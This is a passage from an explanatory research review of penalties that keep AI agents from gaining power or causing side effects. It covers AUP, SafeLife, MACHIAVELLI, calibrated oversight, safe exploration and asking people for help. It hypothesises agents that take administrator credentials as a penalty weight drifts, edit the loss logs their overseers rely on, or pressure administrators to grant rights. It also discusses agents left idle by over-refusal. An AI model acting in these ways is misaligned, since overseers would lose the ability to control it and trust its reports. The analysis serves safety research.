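The best-known measurements of how much such penalties reduce task performance come from AUP without added pessimism. In the 2019 grid worlds, finishing a task incurred a penalty of 1 multiplied by λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished. At the default λ of 0.67, finishing still earned a net reward of 0.33 instead of 1.

At the default weight, the version with a perfect world model achieved the best possible outcome in all five test worlds. It didn't wedge a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt or block a moving pallet.

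The version without a world model penalized disabling the off-switch too little because it compared only one step of inaction. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that weight it would never finish a task. Simulating several steps of inaction corrected the low penalty, and the agent still completed its tasks in the other worlds.

Pessimism can make an agent stop doing useful work at a lower penalty weight λ. Suppose that, under every world model the agent considers, its attainable utility is 0 if it finishes the task and between 0.2 and 0.4 if it does nothing. If the agent bounds the penalty and the scale separately, it divides the largest penalty, 0.4, by the smallest scale, 0.2, and gets a scaled penalty of 2 for finishing. It then stops finishing the task once λ exceeds 0.5, so the default of 0.67 would be too high. Bounding the ratio of penalty to scale jointly avoids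 this, because that ratio is 1 under every world model.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. The danger is that the agent may become willing to do something harmful first. When the upper bound is used as the penalty, taking the credential has a reward of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.7, so the agent takes it once λ falls below 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. A harmless but unfamiliar job with a reward of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.5 becomes attractive only below 0.2. If a designer kept lowering λ until the agent did that job, the agent would already have taken the credential.

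### What AUP cost in SafeLife

SafeLife is a game in which patterns of living cells grow, move and die on a large grid. The agent earns points for creating or removing cells of certain colours, and its side-effect score measures how much it disturbs green patterns that don't affect its points. In the 2020 experiments, Turner and colleagues raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 during training, because an agent penalised too heavily early on would settle for doing nothing before it had learned another way to avoid side effects.

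In a test of different settings on one of the easier tasks, AUP with its default settings earned 98% of the return of the same learning algorithm without a penalty, with just over half the side effects. The main experiment covered four tasks, and the loss of return varied a lot between them.

| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells | Higher | 28% |
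| Removing cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Creating cells among more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Creating cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |

A penalty can't improve the return of an agent that already plays optimally, but these agents were still learning. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to steer them towards useful behaviour. The gains may not carry over to better-trained agents, and all the scores come from levels the agents had trained on. Training took 8 hours of GPU time with AUP and 6 without it.

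The weights that stopped the agent from moving were higher still. When λ rose to 0.5 instead of 0.1, it only became more conservative.

In the grid-world experiments, adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects without hurting performance on the task. In SafeLife, one goal worked well, but four and eight goals performed poorly, which surprised the researchers. They don't have an explanation, although they found that more complex auxiliary rewards were harder to learn. A designer who adds goals to make the penalty account for more of the agent's power could therefore end up with a worse penalty.

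They also tested a cruder penalty on any difference between the current grid and the starting one. It often prevented more side effects than AUP but earned less reward, and when cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned nothing. AUP costs less because it charges little for changes that the agent can easily undo. Suppose the agent can get from either of two states to the other in at most k steps. For any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, attainable utility in the two states then differs by at most

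(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

With SafeLife's γ of 0.97 and k = 3, this is 2.9, while the largest possible difference is 33. The agent can therefore move a crate and put it back with little penalty. A pessimistic agent would lose much of this advantage in unfamiliar places, because if it isn't sure that it can move the crate back, its upper bound on the difference could be as high as 33.

No independent group appears to have repeated the SafeLife experiments.

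### Penalties on labelled actions

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark comes closer to measuring power. Its 134 text adventures have labels showing how much each scene involves money, physical energy, social influence and effects on other people's well-being, and the benchmark adds these up as the player's power. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several agents on ten of the games.

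| Agent | Game points | Power (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 164 |
| Trained with a harm penalty | 27.7 | 106 |
| Trained for points, then half controlled by classifiers | 15.6 | 96 |
| Fully controlled by classifiers | 11.9 | 88 |

The harm penalty lowers an action's Q-value when a classifier predicts that the action is immoral, hurts others or seeks power. It removed 90% of the power the agent had gained over random play, but only 11% of the points. The other method adjusts the agent's choices after training. It lowered power by another 10 but also lowered the score by 12 more points, which was most of what the agent had gained from training. Because these are different methods, the table doesn't show a single trade-off. Mujtaba and colleagues also prioritized detecting harmful actions over avoiding false alarms, which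 is a mild form of pessimism, and their classifiers caught about 90% of harmful actions on average.

A penalty can have little effect on task performance when it applies only to the actions it is meant to discourage. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small language model on command-line tasks and penalized it for each destructive command, such as deleting a whole directory. Destructive commands fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, and the agent issued about three times as many productive commands. The success rate was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference within the noise. But when they used a penalty without any reward for finishing the task, success fell to zero in every run, which they call the "inaction trap".

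Simple rules can identify a destructive command with certainty, but not an administrator's credential that looks like any other credential. A pessimistic power penalty therefore has to cover harmless credentials too, so its downside is likely to be greater than in Li and Shi's work.

### Adjusting the weight after each loss

Turner and colleagues chose λ by trial and error. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it automatically while the agent works. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces the auxiliary Q-values with scores from overseers. An overseer can be anything that gives an action a number, such as a small language model asked how honest the action is.The agent has its own score U(s, a) for each action and picks the one with the highest U(s, a) − λₜ·Δ(s, a), where Δ(s, a) is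 the penalty without a scale. It then observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1, which measures how harmful the action turned out to be, and updates the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η·(ℓₜ − τ)

Here τ is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With τ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless steps cancel one loss.

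CCO applies the weight λ whenever the agent makes a choice, so λ directly scales the penalty on each action. AUP applies λ during training, so it affects the finished agent less directly. In a later note on the SafeLife work, Turner rejects the idea that reward signals "incentivize" a trained system, and compares them to a learning rate that determines how strongly each experience changes it.

Overman and Bayati prove that after T steps

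average loss ≤ τ + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is the weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline. The proof assumes that the baseline never causes a loss, so once λ reaches λ̄, it can't rise further. A single update adds at most η, which means that λ never exceeds λ̄ + η (provided it doesn't start above that). Adding up all the updates shows that the total loss equals τ·T plus the overall change in λ divided by η, and the bound follows.

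The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one designed to defeat the method, but it can be loose early on. With λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0, η = 0.1 and a target of 5%, it allows an average loss of 16% over the first 100 steps and 6.1% over the first 1,000. If people report losses up to D steps late, the bound increases by at most D/T.

A pessimistic penalty could shorten this early period. If every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ, and the agent's own score for an action never exceeds the baseline's by more than B, then a weight λ of B/κ is enough to prevent every loss. For a series of dangerous credentials worth 0.3 each, λ has to reach 4.3 if the penalty is the average, 0.07, but only 0.43 if it is the upper bound, 0.7. If λ starts at zero and η = 0.1, the guarantee allows about 44 harmful logins beyond the target rate with the average, and about 5 with the upper bound. If the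 penalty is zero, no weight is high enough and the guarantee no longer holds.

### What CCO cost

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on two MACHIAVELLI games, *Hero of Kendrickstone* and *Pendragon Rising*, with ten runs of 100 steps for each setting. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, oversaw matters such as honesty and fairness. The loss counted only ethical violations beyond those of the least harmful option, so the agent wasn't penalized for violations it couldn't avoid.

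| Target | Violations, *Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

In *Kendrickstone*, the loosest target (15%) removed two-fifths of the violations without lowering reward. In *Pendragon*, the same target lowered reward by a fifth, and tightening it to 5% lowered reward relatively little further. Rewards varied widely between runs, so small differences mean little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both played the games and counted the violations, so the results depend on how well it recognizes them.

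CCO reduced performance more on 300 coding tasks. With a target of 5%, it cut the violation rate from 55.0% to 5.0%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%. Always choosing the baseline solved 12.0%. Even with a target of 25%, which led to violations on 21.0% of tasks, the agent solved only 19.7%.

Overman and Bayati also compared CCO with fixed-weight AUP in a grid world where an agent walks towards a goal and harms any animals in the cells it enters. Animals are common in summer and rare in winter, and a year lasts 50 steps. The overseers were exact auxiliary Q-values, as in AUP, so the two methods differed only in how they set λ. Their violation rates were similar, at about 22.5% for AUP and 22.9% for CCO, but the total reward was 70 with CCO and 62 with AUP. CCO's violation rate also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points compared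 with 1.3 for AUP.

In sample runs of 70 steps, AUP harmed 88 animals in summer and 19 in winter, while CCO harmed 61 and 55. CCO harmed slightly more animals in total, but it visited 36 cells in winter, while AUP visited 19 and once waited 33 steps without moving. The researchers designed this world to show the benefit of adjusting λ. This experiment is the closest thing to an independent rerun of AUP, but it doesn't test the original findings about side effects or off-switches.

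### One irreversible gain of power

CCO suits small, frequent harms, because each one provides feedback and the agent can make up for it by being more careful later. After an irreversible gain of power, that correction would come too late. A 5% target allows the agent 50 losses in 1,000 steps, and taking permanent control of a network would count as one of them. The agent might also be able to edit the logs that people use to measure its losses.

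Long periods without losses make the problem worse, because λ keeps falling. Suppose the agent starts with λ = 1, a target of 1% and η = 0.1, and refuses a credential with a charge of 0.7 and a reward of 0.3. Every harmless step lowers λ by 0.001. After 572 such steps, λ is below 0.43 and the agent takes the credential, without any new information about it. A target of zero would prevent this drift, but then λ could only rise. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that CCO is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with monitoring of individual actions.

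For irreversible harm, the relevant quantity is the probability of avoiding it at every step. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe instead of averaging losses. An agent with a 0.1% risk at each step has an excellent average, but its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that to 99%, the risk per step has to be about one in 100,000. (Risks added up in the same way in the exploding-bandit experiment.)

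A designer can also adjust λ using the estimated charge instead of observed losses. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly sets a minimum for an agent's worst-case performance and raises the weight during training whenever the agent falls short, so the designer doesn't have to choose a fixed weight. For power, the designer would set a maximum for the upper bound and raise λ until the bound stays below that maximum. λ can then increase before the agent gains power, but the protection depends on how accurate the bound is.

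### How much caution is worth it

The main argument for strong caution, and the one AUP is based on, is that some mistakes can't be undone. Designers can correct a badly specified reward after seeing what it leads to, but only if the agent hasn't already destroyed something they need or made itself impossible to correct.

How much caution is justified depends on the size of the possible loss. Refusing the credential gives up 0.3 and avoids a one-in-ten chance that the agent gains administrator rights. Refusing is better on average if those rights would lead to harm greater than 3. A permanent loss of 1 per step adds up to 250 at AUP's default discount rate, so it would justify refusing whenever the probability is above 0.12%. An agent that plans for the worst listed world model would refuse at any probability, even one in a billion. That is hard to justify by expected harm unless the agent's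 probabilities are unreliable, as they often are for an untried action.

AI developers have faced a similar choice about whole models, though they were judging a model's capabilities rather than setting a penalty inside an agent. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 would be the first model released under Anthropic's stricter ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft, although Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It was the company's first product classified as "High" for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI later treated gpt-5-thinking the same way. Such safeguards have measurable drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++*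 (2026) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, which block harmful exchanges, needed 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Anthropic puts the extra computing power for the new version at about 1%, and the new version refuses 0.05% of traffic. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

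Doing nothing can also cause harm, which is an argument for less caution. For example, an agent that refuses every new credential may be unable to install an urgent security update. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the general problem with two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further information, the agent risks permanently low reward if it tries either action, and it misses the permanently high reward if it tries neither.

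CCO's guarantee also fails if the baseline is harmful. Suppose doing nothing causes a loss on 10% of steps and the target is 5%. Once the agent does nothing, its average loss stays above the target and λ keeps rising, so the agent stays idle while the harm continues.

When a penalty stops an agent from doing useful work, developers also come under pressure to weaken it or switch it off. Turner and colleagues warn that where AUP reduces performance, developers may "cut corners" on safety to stay competitive. A penalty that blocks 99% of dangerous gains in power but is off half the time blocks fewer of them than one that blocks 60% and stays on. This is a reason to remove caution that protects nobody before lowering the confidence level or λ. Joint bounds remove such caution by excluding combinations of worst cases that no single world model contains.

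How much the agent loses by refusing also depends on how long the doubt lasts. If nobody ever finds out what the credential opens, the agent loses the full 0.3. If someone identifies the credential as harmless ten steps later and the agent can still use it then, the agent loses only about 0.012 at a discount rate of 0.996.

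## Reducing uncertainty about power without first acquiring it

A pessimistic penalty can make uncertainty permanent. If the agent assumes that an untried action would give it a lot of power, it avoids the action and gathers no evidence about it, so the penalty never falls. The agent then gives up 0.3 in reward every time it encounters a harmless credential.

Exploration methods avoid this problem because an agent that overestimates an action's value tries the action, and the result corrects the estimate. An agent penalized for gaining power never tests its overestimates of power, and it corrects its underestimates only by taking the action and gaining the power.

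Forcing the agent to explore doesn't solve the problem. The usual exploration guarantees share UCRL2's assumption that the agent can always get back to where it was, but as Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, most physical systems would break before the agent had explored much. An agent that takes control of a network may likewise leave its operators unable to undo it, so evidence about the agent's power has to come from something other than taking the action.

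### Probing the credential

Suppose the agent can probe the unlabelled credential without using it, for example by looking up the account name in a public directory. If the credential belongs to an administrator (world model 2), each probe reveals this half the time, independently of the others. A probe never raises a false alarm and gives the agent no power. After one uneventful probe, the probability of model 2 is

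0.1 × 0.5 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 5.3%

The table shows how two kinds of penalty respond. The first is the worst case among the world models kept by Cohen and Hutter's rule, which here adds models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds 95%. The second is the tail mean.

| Uneventful probes | Probability of model 2 | Charge, 95% of belief | Charge, mean of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
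| 0 | 10% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 5.3% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 0 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 0 | 0.05 |

After the first probe, the agent assigns model 1 a probability of 94.7%, slightly too low for the rule to drop model 2. After the second probe, the probability rises to 97.3%, so the rule drops model 2 and the penalty falls from 0.7 to 0 in one step.

Out of 1,000 such credentials, 100 belong to administrators. The first probe exposes 50 of these and the second exposes 25. The agent takes the remaining 25, along with all 900 harmless ones.

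The agent must either take the credential or leave it, so any rule has to switch somewhere, and a sudden change in behaviour is not in itself a reason to reject this one. Its flaw is that it switches at the same probability whatever is at stake. At a probability of 2.7%, taking the credential for a reward of 0.3 is worthwhile on average if administrator rights would lead to harm of less than about 11. If they could lead to a permanent loss worth 250, the agent should wait for seven uneventful probes.

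With the mean of the worst 5% and λ = 1, the agent would still refuse the credential after two probes and would take it after three. The α set described earlier is stricter. With α just under 0.005, it keeps model 2 until the fifth uneventful probe. An administrator's credential has a 25% chance of passing two probes and a 3% chance of passing five.

All these figures depend on the probes being independent. Suppose the directory hides half of the administrators' accounts, and every probe is a query to that directory. The second query only repeats the first, so the probability of model 2 stays at 5.3%. An agent that counts both as independent evidence would drop model 2 without learning anything new.

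A pessimistic agent may also have no incentive to probe. Suppose it values each plan under the world model where that plan does worst, and it considers probing twice, then taking the credential if neither probe finds anything. Under model 2, the agent would end up taking the credential a quarter of the time, with a net reward of −0.4 each time, so the plan is worth −0.1. Doing nothing is worth 0 under both models, so the agent does nothing. Extra probes bring the plan's worst-case value closer to zero but never above it. To make the agent probe, the designer has to let it take into account, when planning, that its charge can fall as evidence comes in, or reward it directly for reducing uncertainty.

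### Exploring within a budget

Some safe reinforcement learning methods let an agent explore as long as a pessimistic estimate of the cost stays within a budget. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that acts in episodes of H steps. Each step has an unknown cost between 0 and 1, and the expected total per episode must not exceed a budget τ. The agent starts with one known safe policy, whose expected cost c⁰ is below τ.

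Before each episode, the agent estimates costs and transitions from its records and adds to the costs a margin that shrinks with the square root of the count. At first the margins are so large that even the safe policy seems to exceed the budget, but the agent runs it anyway. Once the safe policy's pessimistic cost drops below (τ + c⁰)/2, the agent may use any policy whose pessimistic cost is within the budget. It picks the one with the highest optimistic reward, so it tries new things where the budget allows.

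With probability at least 1 − δ, no policy it ever runs exceeds the budget. The total reward it loses over K episodes, compared with the best policy within the budget, is at most about

H³·√(S³·A·K) / (τ − c⁰)

for S states and A actions, leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with K. A safe policy that uses nearly the whole budget therefore makes learning slow. The proof also limits how long the agent can be stuck with the safe policy, but the limit is very loose. For 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and a gap of 1 between τ and c⁰, it is about 10¹⁸ episodes.

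This approach gets around the no-evidence trap by letting the agent take small risks. Suppose the cost is the charge for power, doing nothing costs 0, and the budget is 0.1 per episode. If the worst-case charge for the credential is 0.7, the agent can take it in one episode out of seven without exceeding the budget. If the credential belongs to an administrator, the agent then has administrator rights in that episode, even though by the theorem's definition there was no violation. (In practice the margins would make such attempts much rarer. With the numbers above, a budget of 1 and a million episodes, the agent could try a completely new action only about once in 600,000 episodes.)

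A budget on expected power is therefore suitable only if a rare gain in power does limited damage. The method also assumes that every episode starts afresh and that the agent observes its costs. Both assumptions can fail when an agent gains administrator rights, because the rights may survive a restart and the agent may not notice that it has gained them.

Liu and colleagues' second algorithm is for an agent that knows a safe policy with a certain cost exists, but doesn't know the policy itself. The total violation of the safety constraint stays below a fixed amount however long the agent runs, but the violations happen in the early episodes. If the constraint limits power, the agent would exceed the limit when it knows least about what it is acquiring.

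*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) extends the idea to continuous states. Its agent considers every world model that is plausible given its data, and a policy counts as safe if its cost is within the budget under all of them. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent uses only safe policies and is rewarded only for visiting places where its predictions are uncertain. This narrows the set of plausible models, so more policies count as safe. The agent then pursues its task. If it pursued the task from the start, it might never enlarge the safe set enough to include the best policy.

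They prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the budget in every episode and ends up close to the best policy it could have reached by safe steps. The proof assumes that similar actions have similar results. A robot arm can move a little further each time, but an agent may have no intermediate step between leaving a credential alone and logging in with it. In that case, the agent can satisfy the guarantee without ever using the credential.

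As and colleagues also assume that the agent knows the cost of every state and action and is unsure only about where actions lead. When the cost is the agent's power, it depends on where actions lead, so the agent would have to calculate it separately under each plausible model.

In tests with a simulated pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, the agent incurred no safety costs in ten episodes of exploration. Without pessimism, the same method incurred some but reached a higher reward. In tasks where the agent saw only camera images, an ensemble of neural networks supplied the plausible models. The agent first collected 200,000 steps of data without penalty for unsafe behaviour, and then broke its limits far less often than the alternatives. An agent that might gain power would need to do this warm-up somewhere isolated, such as a copy of the network, although a credential that gives no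 access in the copy may still give access in the real network.

### Asking for help

A mentor can show the agent what to do in an unfamiliar situation, so that the agent doesn't have to find out by trying. In Plaut and colleagues' algorithms, the agent keeps a list of the situations where it asked for help and the action the mentor took in each. In each new situation, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent takes it if the mentor took the same action in a similar enough situation on the list. Otherwise the agent asks for help, does what the mentor does, and adds the case to the list.

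This relies on an assumption called local generalization. If the agent uses the mentor's action from one situation in another, the chance of catastrophe can differ from that of the mentor's own choice in the new situation by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

Even with that assumption, a mentor isn't always enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps, its chance of causing a catastrophe can approach 100% in the worst case, even though the mentor never causes one. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so asking about one section doesn't help with the others. For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in at least nine-tenths of the sections. Each wrong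 guess adds a one-in-40,000 risk on average, so after about 450,000 of them, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

But if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn, the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's goes to zero as the planned number of steps T grows, and so does the share of steps on which it asks the mentor. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to earning high reward. There, both quantities shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

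| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, in a run of a million steps | Length of run needed for a share of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that these rates are "only barely sublinear" for large n, and suggest that a set of recorded demonstrations could reduce the number of questions. The agent also has to measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly. If an administrator's credential looks almost the same as a harmless one that the mentor has used, the agent won't ask about it. The assumption then fails too, because the two credentials are a small distance apart but carry very different risks.

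The guarantee has a further problem specific to power. Like Cohen and Hutter's, it compares the agent with the mentor, who may use power responsibly. If an agent asks an administrator what to do with an administrator's credential, the administrator might log in, and the agent would learn to do the same. A safer mentor is someone who does the same job with limited rights.

Other agents use different rules for deciding when to ask. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), an agent hands control to a mentor whenever the best return it expects falls to −1 or lower. The agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor on all but slightly more than T^(2/3) of its first T steps, or around 10,000 in a million. If the return included a power penalty, expecting a large penalty could trigger the handover. *When to ASK* (2026) has a trained agent consult a language model when its uncertainty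 is high, whether the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge or from chance. However, the language model's general knowledge won't reveal what a particular credential gives access to, and its answer can't reduce uncertainty due to chance.

### Asking which changes are acceptable

An agent can also ask people what it may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the environment as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The agent may change only the features that its user has explicitly permitted it to change. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch, but boxes, doors and a carpet are in the way. The robot starts from the best policy that has no unapproved side effects, and can then ask whether it may change some of the other features.

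The robot chooses its question by minimax regret. The regret of a question is how much less the robot earns than it would have earned with the best question, given what the user really permits. The robot picks the question whose largest possible regret is smallest.

For example, suppose an agent may ask about only one of three unapproved changes. Using the credential would earn 0.3, restarting a server 0.2 and editing a settings file 0.1. If it asks about the credential, the worst case is that the user refuses but would have allowed the restart, for a regret of 0.2. If it asks about either of the others, the worst case is that the user would have allowed the credential, for a regret of 0.3. The agent therefore asks about the credential. It needs no probabilities to make this choice, so it can use the method even if its world models don't have any. *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored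 Markov Decision Processes* (2018), a short version of the work, reports that the method is faster than a more exhaustive search and finds better questions than the best known heuristic.

The 2018 method assumes that the robot already knows a safe policy. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* drops this assumption and tries to minimize the average number of questions needed to find a safe policy or prove that none exists. Suppose the robot can reach the switch only by dirtying the carpet, or by both moving a box and opening a door, and each permission has an even chance of being granted. The robot needs 1.75 questions on average if it asks about the carpet first and 2.25 if it asks about the box first.

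Permission doesn't show how much power the credential gives, though, because a user may say yes without knowing that it belongs to an administrator. The agent should also ask what the credential gives access to, and treat the answer as another probe. If people wrongly describe 5% of administrators' credentials as harmless, and never make the opposite mistake, a reply of "harmless" lowers the probability of model 2 from 10% to about 0.6%, slightly further than four of the earlier probes would.

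A user might also approve ten small access rights one at a time without noticing that together they give the agent control of the network. To prevent this, the agent would have to calculate the charge for the whole combination and include it in the question. That again requires an upper bound on power and a user with time to read the question.

### What the agent gains from certainty

An agent whose penalty grows with its uncertainty has a reason to investigate. Suppose it could get a complete and truthful answer about the credential before deciding whether to take it. It would take it only in the nine cases out of ten where the credential is harmless, and its average net reward would be 0.27. An agent that uses the average penalty expects 0.23 without the answer, so the answer adds only 0.04. An agent that uses the upper bound would refuse the credential without the answer and earn nothing,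 so the answer adds 0.27.

If the answer requires read access to the company's private directory, and this access has a known charge of 0.05, only the pessimistic agent will want it. The access becomes more valuable with every unlabelled credential the agent expects to find. So pessimism can lead an agent to acquire power it would not otherwise have sought.

Information can also be a form of power. Suppose an agent has ten credentials, exactly one of which is an administrator's, and time to use only one. Its attainable utility is 0.27 if it picks at random and 0.9 if it knows which one is the administrator's. A probe that identifies the right credential can more than triple the agent's power, even if it leaves the network unchanged. A penalty on power includes this increase if power is calculated in the averaged world model, but not if it is calculated in each model and then averaged, because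 the ‌second method assumes the agent already knows which model is true.

A partial fix is to keep the directory access in a separate service that answers limited questions, such as whether a particular credential is safe to use. The agent then doesn't need the access itself, and the service can withhold information about which credentials are powerful. But withholding an answer may reveal that a credential is powerful, and someone has to protect the service against an agent that benefits from favourable answers.

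People are another source of uncertainty. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) considers an agent that runs a car factory and is penalized when its production is hard to predict. The penalty discourages gambling and encourages the agent to gather information, but it also gives the agent an incentive to pressure the people around it to become more predictable. Holtman notes that this is nothing new in safety design, since road engineers use many kinds of signals to make drivers predictable. The danger is that the agent might apply more pressure than is compatible with human freedom or dignity.

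He penalizes uncertainty about production, but penalizing uncertainty about power can create the same incentive. Suppose the agent has asked for administrator rights, which would increase its power by 0.7, and half of its world models predict that the administrator will agree. The mean and standard deviation of the predicted increase are both 0.35. If the penalty is the mean plus two standard deviations, it is 0.35 + 2 × 0.35 = 1.05, which is more than the largest possible increase. The agent could lower the penalty to 0.7 by persuading the administrator to promise the rights. Under this formula, making the dangerous outcome certain lowers the penalty whenever that outcome's probability is already above 20%.

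Capping the charge at the highest value that any model predicts removes that incentive. The agent then gains only when people predictably refuse. It might still press administrators to adopt rigid rules, which could leave them less able to respond in an emergency. Holtman's remedy is for people to change the penalty through the input terminal they use to update the agent's goals. His agent has no incentive to make their use of the terminal more predictable, but the pressure still applies to everything else they do that could affect it. The remedy also depends on someone noticing the pressure in time.

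Pessimism can also lead an agent to choose a familiar action that increases its power instead of an unfamiliar one that doesn't. Suppose an agent can finish a task either with a privileged account it has used a thousand times or by opening a new text file. Using the account is known to raise the agent's attainable utility by 0.3. Opening the file would not raise it at all, but because that action is unfamiliar, the upper bound on the estimated increase is 0.8. If the rewards are equal, an agent penalised according to the upper bound uses the account, so the penalty leads it to gain power.

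The designer could reduce the penalty from the upper bound to the average plus a fraction w of the gap between the two. If the average penalty for the file is 0.01, the agent prefers the file to the account only when w is below 0.367. But it refuses the unlabelled credential, which has a reward of 0.3, only when w is above 0.365. In this example, only values of w between 0.365 and 0.367 get both decisions right, and a designer who doesn't know which unfamiliar actions are harmless couldn't find them.

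A separate limit on known power works better here. If the agent is barred from actions that are certain to raise its attainable utility by more than 0.2, it can't use the account. It has to leave the task unfinished until a probe or a person clears the file.
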